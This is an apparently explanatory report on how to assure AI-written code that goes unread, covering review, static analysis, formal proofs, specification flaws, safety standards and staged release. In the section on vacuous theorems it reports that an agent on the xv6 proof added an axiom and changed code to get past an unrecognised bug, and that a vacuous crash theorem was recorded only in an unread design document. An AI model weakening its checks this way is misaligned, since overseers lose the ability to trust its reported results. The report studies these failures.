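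These miss rates are far higher than the 1% that current models achieved on short programs with written requirements. One reason is that reviewers often don't know what the code is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one error in each of five functions, each breaking a professional convention such as how to interpolate interest rates. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the convention was apparent from the code. All five reviews of the interest-rate function raised a different concern and declared the method correct. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know how yen divide has no reason to object to the code containing the yen fault.

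AI tools can find faults that other methods miss. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that by February 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had fixed more than 100 issues found by AI analysis. Conventional static analysers could not have found some of these. Curl's lead developer cautioned that the AI tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

Static analysers apply fixed rules to every line without running the code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two of them, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human-checked answers for 1,080 AI-written samples, 61% of which were secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure, close to the actual share, but its verdicts on individual samples matched the checked answers only 65% of the time. CodeQL's matched 61% of the time, no better than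 calling every sample secure.

The analysers do no better on ordinary errors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) found that static tools caught between 16% and 70% of all errors in AI code that uses software libraries, depending on the model and dataset. They estimate that an ideal static tool could catch at most 48.5% to 77%. The remaining errors depend on things that are not in the code, such as what the user wanted.

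### Whether people should have to read everything

Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian and the security organisation OWASP require a person to review every pull request. Monperrus argues that this rule has become harmful because a person facing hundreds of lines of plausible code approves it when it looks right and the tests pass. The approval then adds delay and only an appearance of assurance. People also cannot keep up with agents, so they skim more as the queue grows. A well-tested function that nobody has read could then be safer than a skimmed one, especially if the team tests less because it trusts the skim.

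*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives this position some support. It examines whether lenient review was letting more defective AI code through at a company that told developers to double their output. Developers who merged AI-labelled changes opened more bug fixes within a week, but also more new features. After allowing for this extra activity, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The method cannot show whether a fix concerned the earlier change, so it could have missed a real effect.

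Monperrus proposes that agents do the reviewing, and that part of the argument is much weaker. The paper presents no new data and relies heavily on agents' scores on SWE-bench, which measure whether patches pass tests. The reviewers that Shen and colleagues studied accepted nearly half of the wrong patches even at their best setting. Monperrus suggests requiring several agents to agree, but related models can miss the same errors.

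Human review also has benefits beyond finding faults. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that over 95% of AI comments concerned code defects or improvements, whereas people also asked questions to understand the code and passed on knowledge. One developer told Newman and colleagues that review was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product. If nobody at the payment company understands the function, it will take longer to repair when it fails.

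The evidence is against making people skim everything, but it doesn't show that tests can replace reading. An accountant could work out 60 expected payments in the hour it takes to skim a long program, and those might well expose more wrong sums than skimming would. But no number of expected payments would expose the line that sets the discount to zero when the database fails. Reading is most valuable for finding faults like that one, which the tests cannot trigger.

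Even Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, so the practical disagreement is over routine work. Meta already divides its changes this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that scores each change for risk, applies fixed rules, has a language model review it and runs automated checks. It accepts changes that pass every stage and sends the rest to people. In the paper's example, flagging the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores catches 60% of those that cause incidents in live use. A flagged change is more than 13 times as likely as an unflagged one to cause an incident, so a reader's time is much better spent on it.

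RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and accepted over 331,000. Meta later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR deliberately selects low-risk changes, so these ratios do not show that automated review is better than human review. A fair test would randomly assign changes of equal risk to RADAR or to human reviewers. Meta always requires human review for automated tasks with "test" in their names, because a bad change to the tests could hide later faults.

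The payment company can read only selected parts of a function. A simple tool can list every place where the code catches an error, contacts another system, reads a file or the clock, or compares an input with a fixed value. In the discount example, the list would contain the database lookup and the caught error. Someone who knows the company's contracts could read both in a minute and change the function to send the invoice to a clerk whenever the lookup fails.

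## What formal proof covers and leaves out

Someone reading a program's code can still overlook a line that matters. Formal verification replaces the reader's judgement with a machine-checked proof that the program meets a precisely written specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, including those nobody has tested.

### Proving a small function

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of a whole number, so that 123 becomes 321. It returns 0 if the result is too large for a 32-bit integer. For a positive number x, *cur* holds the digits still to be reversed and *res* holds those already reversed. Each pass moves the last digit of *cur* to the end of *res*.

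| Pass | cur | res |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 123 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 0 | 321 |

The specification defines the right answer as h(x, 0), where

$$h(0,r)=r, \qquad h(c,r)=h\bigl(\lfloor c/10\rfloor,\;10r+(c \bmod 10)\bigr)\ \text{ for } c>0,$$

except that h is 0 if the new second number would be too large.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a fact that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. Here, h(cur, res) always equals h(x, 0). This holds at the start because *cur* is x and *res* is 0. Each pass changes *cur* and *res* as the definition changes c and r, so h(cur, res) stays the same. If the result becomes too large, both the function and h give 0. Otherwise *cur* loses a digit on each pass until it reaches 0. Then h(0, res) is *res*, so the function returns the right answer. This argument works for every positive x, and a short extra step deals with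 negative numbers.

The team's tool translates the function and its specification into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step of the proof follows from fixed rules. The agent may not change the function or the theorem, and its proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. That rules out "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this proof, which is about 150 lines long, in about two minutes.

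### Why the sample size stops mattering

In the formula for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), w(x) is 1 for every input on which the program is wrong. A proof shows that w(x) is 0 for every x, so

$$\text{pfd}=\sum_x Q(x)\cdot 0 = 0$$

whatever the operational profile Q is. The claim therefore doesn't depend on a sample, and it still holds if the company expands into Kuwait or a dishonest supplier chooses the inputs. Testers could try all 4.3 billion inputs of the digit-reversing function. They could not do so for a function of two 64-bit numbers, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, but a proof about such a function can be just as short.

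Repeated attempts make test results less reliable, but they don't weaken a proof, because a working checker rejects every wrong proof however many the agent tries. The company therefore doesn't need to trust the agent that wrote the proof, but it does need to trust the checker, since an agent with thousands of attempts could stumble on a fault in it.

### What can still be wrong

Sion and April set out two conditions for a correct program. The program P must satisfy the specification S. The specification, together with assumptions W about the environment, must also guarantee the requirement R, which is what the customer actually wants:

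$$P\models S \qquad\text{and}\qquad S\wedge W\models R.$$

A proof about the program establishes only the condition on the left. Suppose the company proves its payment function against a specification in which every currency divides into hundredths. The proof succeeds because the function makes the same mistake. Suppose also that the proof assumes the contract database always responds. If the specification is wrong for a share s of invoices, and the assumptions fail for a share e, then the most the company can claim is

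$$\text{pfd}\le s+e.$$

If one invoice in 2,000 is in yen and one database lookup in 500 times out, the two rates add up to one in 400, even though the proof contains no error.

If the company estimates s and e by sampling real invoices, the sample-size limit still applies in full. The proof still helps, because a person can read ten lines of specification much more carefully than a thousand lines of code. It can also justify a high probability that the code has no faults, though no higher than the assessor's confidence in the specification, the assumptions and the checker.

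The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that systems fail far more often because they meet circumstances their specifications did not anticipate than because of simple coding errors. For example, the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, its assumptions about the flight no longer held and the system failed catastrophically.

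### Two objections from 1993

Littlewood and Strigini had two objections to relying on proofs. Proofs can contain errors, whether people or software produce them, and an assessor who learns that a proof is wrong still knows nothing about the program's failure rate. A proof also covers only a formal description of the product and its environment, which may differ from the real ones. A bridge builder can allow for an imperfect model by making the beams stronger than the model requires, but software has no clear equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs, but not to remove the mismatch between description and reality.

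Later experience supports both predictions. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah fed random programs to CompCert, a C compiler whose central parts have a machine-checked proof. They found errors in the unproved parts, but in about six years of computer time they found no wrong translations by the proved parts. In 2017, a team at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems. None were in the proved protocols. Most were in the unproved code that connected the systems to the network and storage, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools.

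Errors in proofs are now a much smaller problem when a small kernel checks every step, but they remain a concern with larger verification tools. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how random testing led to 50 bug fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Researchers have also fuzzed the verifier and compiler of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. A compiler fault is especially dangerous because it can turn a correctly proved program into a wrong one without anyone noticing. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, gives only a verdict that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

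A proof can still rest on a model that doesn't match the real machine. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved theorems about the compiled machine code of xv6, a small operating system, so they didn't have to trust the compiler. They still had to trust a formal description of the RISC-V processor that xv6 runs on, and they found a bug in it. The description allowed one processor core to restore an entry in the memory tables that another core had just deleted. To check the rest of their hardware model, they compared it with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. So whether the theorems apply to real machines depends partly on tests.

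### What agents can prove in late 2026

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Small programs are now easy to prove correct if someone has written the specification.

In *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of about 1,000 competition problems published in May, the strongest model wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2% and an acceptable proof for 13.8%. It did all three for 6.8%. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used their company's tool to produce Lean proofs for every problem, given the specification and code. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole set cost $1,792.

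The model was newer, and it could also revise each proof after seeing Lean's errors. This feedback seems to matter a great deal. *Eureka* (2026) reports that on VERINA, another verification benchmark, systems using Lean's feedback proved at least 84.7% of the tasks, while general-purpose models without it proved at most 19.6%, even with 128 attempts each. Progress on Dafny programs has also been quick. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model's success rate at filling in missing proof hints rose from about 68% to 89%.

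Agents can also help prove much larger programs correct. The xv6 system has 6,657 lines of code, and its proof has 1.6 million. Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished the proof in 102 days, including time spent building their framework, and found 11 bugs in xv6. They had to do much of the design themselves because the agents were poor at choosing useful abstractions and at reasoning about work done in parallel. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports a 29-day project on an engine that compiles programs while they run, with a proof about 75 times as long as the code.

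The longest proofs are in mathematics. Fountoulakis and colleagues cite Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI produced largely on its own in 11 days. They also cite the company Axiom's 24-day project to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which produced about 43 million lines. Nobody could read a proof that long, but readers need only check that its final statement and definitions are the right ones.

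### Theorems that promise too little

An agent that cannot prove a theorem may be able to prove an easier one. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification. Such a specification, which *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls unsound, accepts wrong answers, as a faulty test oracle can.

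In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified code. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those did not state what the result should be. Dafny had still checked other properties, such as that the programs would finish. The example in the method's instructions also lacked a statement of the expected result, which may be why the model left it out. About 93% of the programs passed their tests, but verification added very little to that evidence.

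The team's own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, although errors in translation or in the tests could have caused some of the failures.

A specification can also repeat the program's mistake. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs with their written requirements, without mentioning that the programs were wrong. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of them. Most of the other attempts failed verification or produced invalid specifications. But in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or 7%, the verifier accepted a faulty program. In 111 of those cases the specification repeated the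 program's mistake, and in 74 it was too weak to expose it. The models ran with their reasoning turned off, so current agents may do considerably better. The company can reduce this risk by having someone write the specification before any code exists.

Even experts can fail to notice that a theorem is vacuous. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether all the work was finished. It replied that the theorem about surviving a crash was vacuous, because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk instead of the one in use when it crashed. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. Another agent had changed the code and added an axiom to get past a bug that it had not recognised. Lean and similar systems can list the axioms behind a theorem, so people can find an added axiom without reading the proof.

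Specifications can omit important properties. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software written by agents. A verifier confirmed 49,280 separate conditions, but in one case the proof was correct and "the relevant property had never been specified". Speed is also easy to leave out. *AxDafny* (2026) translated 52 verified solutions to medium-difficulty problems into Python and tested them. Only six passed, and 44 ran out of time. The main xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so the researchers ran the system to confirm that it prints.

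Testers can check a specification by giving it right and wrong answers to judge, as they would test an oracle. Serbanuta and colleagues did this for 658 of their 1,007 specifications and had agents review 209 of the other 349. Fountoulakis and colleagues sometimes have one agent translate a formal statement back into ordinary mathematical prose without seeing the original, and another compare the translation with the original. They acknowledge that separate reviewers can still make the same mistake. The accountant's 20 invoices would also be a good test of a specification, because one that divides yen into hundredths would give the wrong sum for one of the invoices.

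### The gap in numerical software

Proofs build on libraries of earlier results, and those libraries cover some subjects much better than others. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean. Of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas, only 13 concern numerical methods, meaning the accuracy, stability or convergence of calculations on a computer. Much scientific and engineering software depends on such methods.

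They are therefore building VSCL, a Lean library that already contains about 1.7 million lines. Many of its theorems bound the effect of rounding. In the standard model of computer arithmetic, each addition gives

$$\mathrm{computed}(a+b)=(a+b)(1+\delta),\qquad |\delta|\le u,$$

where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. If a program adds n positive numbers one after another, each number goes through at most n − 1 roundings, so the relative error of the total is at most

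$$(1+u)^{n-1}-1\approx (n-1)u.$$

For 1,000 numbers this is about 0.006%. The bound covers every such list, whereas a test covers only the lists that testers tried.

The bound also no longer applies if the running total exceeds about 3.4 × 10³⁸, because a single-precision program then returns infinity. VSCL's error bounds currently assume that no result is too large or too small for the computer to represent. The library also does not yet prove that a compiled program performs the operations its theorems describe. It therefore could not by itself have certified the competition's QR kernels.

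The shortage of earlier results makes new proofs slower but does not prevent them. Fountoulakis and colleagues gave an agent 60 statements from research papers, and it proved all of them with and without access to the library VSCL. When the library contained useful results, access to it cut the average time by more than half. But building such a library is expensive. One 13-hour run cost about $1,300 at the prices developers pay for direct access to a model, although subscriptions made most of the work much cheaper.

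### Answers that carry their own check

Sometimes the user can check each answer instead of proving anything about the program that produced it. Fountoulakis and colleagues trace this idea in numerical computing to Alan Turing, who in 1948 used the difference I − AB to judge whether a matrix B was close to the inverse of A. If the size of this difference is r, and r is below 1, then

$$\frac{\lVert A^{-1}-B\rVert}{\lVert B\rVert}\le\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

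With ordinary numbers, suppose a program gives 0.1428 as the inverse of 7. Since 7 × 0.1428 is 0.9996, r is 0.0004, and the answer is within about 0.04% of the true value. The user can work this out without knowing how the program works or who wrote it.

The QR competition's checker works the same way. It computes its two error measures from only the matrix and the kernel's answer, so a user could check every answer and switch to the standard routine when one fails. An unreliable kernel would then waste time instead of producing bad results. But the check takes about as much arithmetic as the factorisation itself, so it would reduce the time saved by using the kernel.

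| Output | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a large number | Multiply them | Nothing |
| A formal proof | Run the proof checker | Whether the theorem is the right one |
| The inverse of a matrix | Calculate I − AB | Whether the matrix describes the real problem |
| A delivery schedule | Go through every constraint | Whether a cheaper schedule exists |

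A claim that no schedule can meet a set of constraints is harder to check, because the user has no schedule to examine. The program that searched for one has to supply a proof that none exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes how agents built verified checkers for the output of such programs. Independent reviewers still found defects in the specifications, and even in published standards. The team also relied on unproved code to read the files, and no person had reviewed that code. Using two checkers for each file format helped, because errors that would have gone unnoticed showed up as disagreements between the checkers.

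Most programs can't be checked this way, even if their individual answers can. Anyone can confirm that a sorted list is in order and still contains the same items, but this doesn't show that the program will sort the next list correctly. The user has to check every answer, which works only if a rejected answer does no harm. A flight-control program that must act within a tenth of a second may have no time to try again.

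Many other kinds of work are not easy to check. To find out whether a summary leaves out something important, someone has to read the original. Unless a proof comes with it, a claim that a program has no security holes is as hard to confirm as it was to establish. The payment function's work is easy to check only in part. The function could return its working with each sum, including the currency, the number of decimal places and the contract clause behind the discount. A small proved checker could then confirm the arithmetic and compare the decimal places with an official list of currencies, which would catch both the yen fault and the dinar fault. The checker could not confirm that the function had applied the right contract.

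## Which artifacts can be accepted unread

A checker can confirm only part of the payment function's work, so the company still has to decide whether to use the function without reading it. That depends on whether the evidence is strong enough given how much harm a wrong payment would do.

### Setting the target and checking the evidence

Suppose people use an artifact N times a year, and a failure that nobody catches in time costs c. Someone catches and reverses a share r of the failures before they cost anything. If the owner will accept an average loss of L a year, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) must satisfy

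$$\text{pfd}\le\frac{L}{N\,c\,(1-r)}.$$

The company makes 438,000 payments a year. If it will accept an average loss of $500 a year, and each wrong payment costs $5,000 and goes uncaught, the pfd can be at most one in 4.4 million, which is the earlier target of one wrong payment in ten years. If a clerk catches nine wrong payments in ten, a pfd of one in 440,000 is enough, and the company needs only a tenth as many tests. This calculation suits losses that the owner can absorb. Where a single failure could kill someone, the owner has to start from the chance of that failure ever happening.

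With a target p, the team can ask five questions about its evidence.

| Question | What to add if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can someone notice a failure and undo it in time? | A safeguard that blocks the harmful action, or a stricter target |
| Can the team run about 3/p independent tests? | A proof, or a reading that shows which inputs the code treats alike |
| Do the test inputs match real use? | A trial alongside the existing process, or a filter that diverts unfamiliar inputs |
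| Would the oracle recognise every kind of failure? | Answers from an independent source, such as an accountant working from the contracts |
| Are the tests new to the agent? | A fresh holdout set, or extra tests to allow for repeated attempts |

If every answer is yes, the test results justify accepting the artifact unread, provided it can access only the files and networks it needs. If any answer is no, the team needs evidence that addresses that gap.

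The National Research Council recommends writing such reasoning down as a "dependability case", which sets out the claim, its assumptions and the evidence. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should take at most a tenth of the effort of building it. A dependability case suits unread code because a manager who could never review the code can still check where the test invoices came from and how many attempts the agent had.

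### Three artifacts

The table applies the procedure to a one-off script, the payment function, and a function that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. The test counts are for 95% confidence.

| | Data script | Payment function | Shutdown function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 wrong record in 200 | 1 wrong payment in 4.4 million | 1 missed emergency in 10,000 |
| Passed tests needed | 600 | 26 million, allowing 20 attempts | 30,000 |
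| Weakest assumption | The clerk notices wrong records | Test invoices resemble future ones | Simulated emergencies resemble real ones |
| What must carry the claim | Testing | Testing, plus a small safeguard that someone has inspected or proved | Proof and inspection |

The script moves 40,000 supplier records into a new system. Correcting a wrong record later costs $5 of a clerk's time, and the company will accept $1,000 of corrections, so up to 200 records may be wrong. Nobody has to predict an operational profile, because the script will process only these records. A clerk can compare 600 randomly chosen records with the originals in five hours, at 30 seconds each. If the clerk overlooks half of the mistakes at random, 600 comparisons that find no mistakes support only an upper limit of one wrong record in 100, which could mean $2,000 of corrections. A computer can also compare the number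 of records and the total balance before and after the move, which covers every record.

The company can accept the script unread if it keeps the original data, so that it can undo the whole job. The main danger is that someone later reuses the script for work where mistakes matter more. The National Research Council calls this "criticality creep" and gives the example of a moving map in a cockpit, which is not meant to be critical but which a pilot may come to depend on.

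One core could run 26 million tests of the payment function in about seven hours, but the company would need 60 years to receive that many invoices. Suppose it has a five-year archive of 2.19 million invoices that the agent has never seen, and knows the right payment for each. If the function passes them all within 20 attempts, the company can claim a pfd below about one in 365,000, or 1.2 wrong payments a year. Artificial invoices would raise the number of tests, but they would be based on someone's guess about the company's suppliers. If the company tests only on the archive, it also needs a safeguard that stops 11 of every 12 wrong payments to reach the target.

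The shutdown function closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. Suppose it is needed once a year, a failure to act would cause an explosion that nobody could undo, and the owner will accept one explosion in 10,000 years. If each simulated emergency takes a minute, 1,000 cores could run the required 30,000 in half an hour. But the plant may have had only three real emergencies, so engineers have to invent most of the simulated ones, and a mistake in their model of the plant could affect every test.

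This function is also short because it only compares a pressure reading with a limit. An engineer can read it in minutes, and an agent can prove that the function sends the signal whenever the reading exceeds the limit. There is therefore no good reason to leave it unread. Engineers still have to check the limit, the sensor and the valve, and the simulations help find mistakes in the assumptions behind the proof.

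A low probability of failure on demand (pfd) is not enough for the shutdown function, because a version that shut the plant down every minute would never miss an emergency. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) treat needless shutdowns as a separate kind of failure and measure them per hour. If the owner will accept one needless shutdown in five years, the function has to process 15 years of normal readings without causing one. The plant's records could supply those readings.

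### What safety standards ask for

IEC 61508 is a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for electronic systems that protect people. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). An annex to the current edition, from 2010, lists how much failure-free history existing software needs for each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce these figures, shown here for 95% confidence.

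| Level | Allowed pfd | Failure-free demands | Allowed dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

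The annex bases the required operating history on the strict end of each SIL range. Ladkin uses the lenient end, which requires a tenth as much history. The shutdown function's target is on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, so the function needs 30,000 demands under either method.

Ladkin and Littlewood have heard from assessors that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and declare their software good enough for a level. They write that this generally fails because the conditions the statistics depend on do not hold. They also find it odd that the standard sets a numerical target for a safety function but does not require anyone to show that the function's software meets its share of that target. The standard recommends development methods instead.

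IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the software part of a third edition, keeps this approach. The draft states that the probability of failures caused by design faults "cannot in general be quantified", yet it lets developers claim the target if they have met all the standard's requirements. For a single safety system, it does not allow targets below one failure in 100,000 demands or one in a billion hours.

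The avionics standard DO-178C rejects software failure rates more firmly. Daniels and Tudor report that it defines levels of development rigour but does not allow engineers to convert a level into a failure rate and use it like a hardware failure rate. The standard also offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of development, because the methods available when it was written in 2011 "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the avionics process is best understood as producing evidence that software has no dangerous faults at all. That would explain how engineers can rely on such software to meet failure rates far too low to confirm by testing.

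British assessors use probabilities, but they limit how low a failure probability anyone may claim. According to Littlewood and Rushby, they commonly accept no claim better than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands for any system. Guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends a limit of one in 100,000 for faults that could defeat several safety systems at once. These limits allow for doubts that testing cannot remove, such as whether the safety requirements are right. Under a limit of one in 10,000, a team gains nothing by running far more than 30,000 tests.

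British nuclear practice can also require software to pass testing without a single failure. Burns and Littlewood explain in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that after any failure the software is fixed, and assessors then treat it as a new program and restart the testing.

### Rules for code that AI writes

The next edition of IEC 61508 will do little to settle how engineers should treat AI-written code. On AI, the 2025 draft of the software part only refers readers to outside guidance. The new edition will have revised explanations and examples in the annex on operating history, according to IEC. IEC closed voting on the general part on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

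A draft clause published by BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to one class of AI algorithm only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause appears to cover AI that runs inside a safety system, while an agent that writes ordinary code would more naturally count as a development tool. The 2025 draft has a mandatory annex on confidence in such tools, which covers how to classify a tool and how far its history of use can support that confidence. An agent whose underlying model changes several times a year would have trouble building that history.

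For now, the existing coding standards apply. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) answered a colleague who thought AI was inexorably replacing conventional code in safety-critical systems. Ladkin wrote that standards such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars govern coding in most safety-critical industries.

*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a way to use AI under the car standard. AI tools would design the software, write code and tests, and carry out reviews. Engineers would classify each tool and check the results with static analysis and code coverage. These checks are useful, but they would have missed the dinar fault, which can go undetected even at 100% coverage.

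Less critical software has even fewer rules. Stanford Law School notes that auditors have no method for assessing software that agents built and tested against imitations of other services, and that insurers have no category for it. It suggests that vendors might eventually offer warranties tied to satisfaction scores or scenario coverage. Such warranties would give vendors a financial reason to measure them properly.

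### Limiting what unread code can do

A team can reduce the harm unread code can do instead of gathering more evidence about it. The payment function only has to return a number, so the company can run it without network access and let a separate, inspected program send the money. If that program's limits cut the cost of a wrong payment from $5,000 to $500, the tolerable probability of failure on demand (pfd) rises from one in 4.4 million to one in 440,000.

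Isolation also determines how much code needs strong evidence. Under IEC 61508, as Ladkin and Littlewood explain, software that engineers cannot separate from a safety function takes on that function's integrity level. An unread report generator in the same program as the shutdown function would therefore need the same assurance as that function. Separating them on one computer means stopping the report generator from changing the shutdown function's data or using up its processor time.

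Weak separation between programs has caused serious failures. The National Research Council describes how the warship USS Yorktown lost propulsion in 1997 after a software failure. An engineer blamed inadequate separation between programs in the way the ship's operating system had been set up.

### A complex program with a simple safeguard

Littlewood and Rushby calculate how much a simple safeguard can add to a system's safety. They consider a system with two channels, A and B, either of which can make it safe on its own. A is complex and almost certainly has faults, while B is so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning it will never fail. The idea came from Sizewell B, where the protection software has about 100,000 lines of code and the hard-wired backup is far simpler.

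Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

$$P(\text{system fails})\le P(A\text{ fails and }B\text{ is imperfect})=p_A\,p_B.$$

Multiplying is justified here because imperfection is a fixed property of B. For an engineer who already knows p_A, learning that B has a flaw doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. The failure probabilities of two ordinary programs can't simply be multiplied, because the programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. The bound is also cautious, since it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

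Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect. The system's probability of failing on a demand is then at most one in 100,000. Showing this directly would take 300,000 passed tests, while supporting A's figure takes about 3,000.

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same uncertainty can affect both. Suppose there is an even chance that the engineers misunderstood the requirements. If they did, A fails on one demand in 100 and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. If they did not, both probabilities are close to zero. Multiplying the two averages gives one in 4,000, but the average of the product is one in 2,000.

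Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding C, the assessor's probability of some shared problem that defeats both channels:

$$\text{pfd}\le C+p_A\,p_B.$$

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which makes the bound in the example one in 50,000. Improving the channels soon stops helping, because the bound can't fall below C. If p_A and p_B were each one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000.

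A safeguard on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 failed because it shared a flaw with the system it was meant to check. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was generating the right commands but could not send them. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system was designed to discard its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Both the fuel control and the warning relied on the designers' mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a safeguard should monitor what safety actually requires, such as fuel in every tank, rather than whether a component meets its own specification.

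Even careful analysis can leave a simple channel imperfect. Burns and Littlewood, who extend the bound to systems that run continuously, describe a method for checking the timing of messages on a network used in cars. Researchers published a proof of the method in 1994, and manufacturers used it for at least 20 million cars before someone found a flaw in the proof in 2007, though the flaw would not have caused missed deadlines. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" safeguard, which can fail on at most a tiny share of demands. Allowing for these failures adds at most that share to the bound.

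For the payment company, A is the unread function and B is a small checker that sends doubtful payments to a clerk. The archive tests support a pfd of one in 365,000 for the function, so the company can meet its target if the checker has less than about an 8% chance of being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for combining such figures, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the company is 95% confident in the function's figure and 90% confident in the checker's, it can be 85% confident in the combined claim.

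Errors shared by the function and the checker may still determine how many wrong payments get through. If the contract database is out of date for one invoice in 100,000, both will use the wrong discount, and the company will send about four wrong payments a year.

### Releasing software in stages

A team can also release unread software to a few users, watch for failures, and expand only if there are none. Suppose the first stage handles n₁ demands without a failure. The zero-failure bound then puts the pfd below 3/n₁ with 95% confidence. If the next stage handles n₂ demands, the expected number of failures in it is at most

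$$\frac{3\,n_2}{n_1}.$$

This allows up to six failures if the second stage is twice as large as the first, and up to 300 if it is 100 times as large. Several modest increases are therefore much safer than one small trial followed by a full release.

Before each increase, the team has to wait long enough for any failures to be noticed. If suppliers take 30 days to complain, a function with a pfd of one in 100 would send 360 wrong payments before the first complaint. Sending only 5% of invoices through the function would reduce this to 18. Monitoring can miss failures, as a test oracle can. For example, an overpaid supplier may not complain. The first stage should be a random sample of invoices, since a trial with domestic suppliers would provide no evidence about payments in dinars.

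One objection is that staged release tests software on its users. People in the first stage take a risk, often without knowing it, for the benefit of those who get the software later. The usual reply is that every release exposes users to faults that testing missed, and staging reduces the number of people affected. This reply holds only if the team has already done the testing it could do without exposing users. The payment company could run its whole archive through the function in under 40 minutes. If it skipped this and waited for complaints, it would expose its suppliers to a risk it could have reduced itself. It should also run the function alongside the existing process before the first stage, tell the suppliers in that stage that they are part of it, and correct mistakes quickly.

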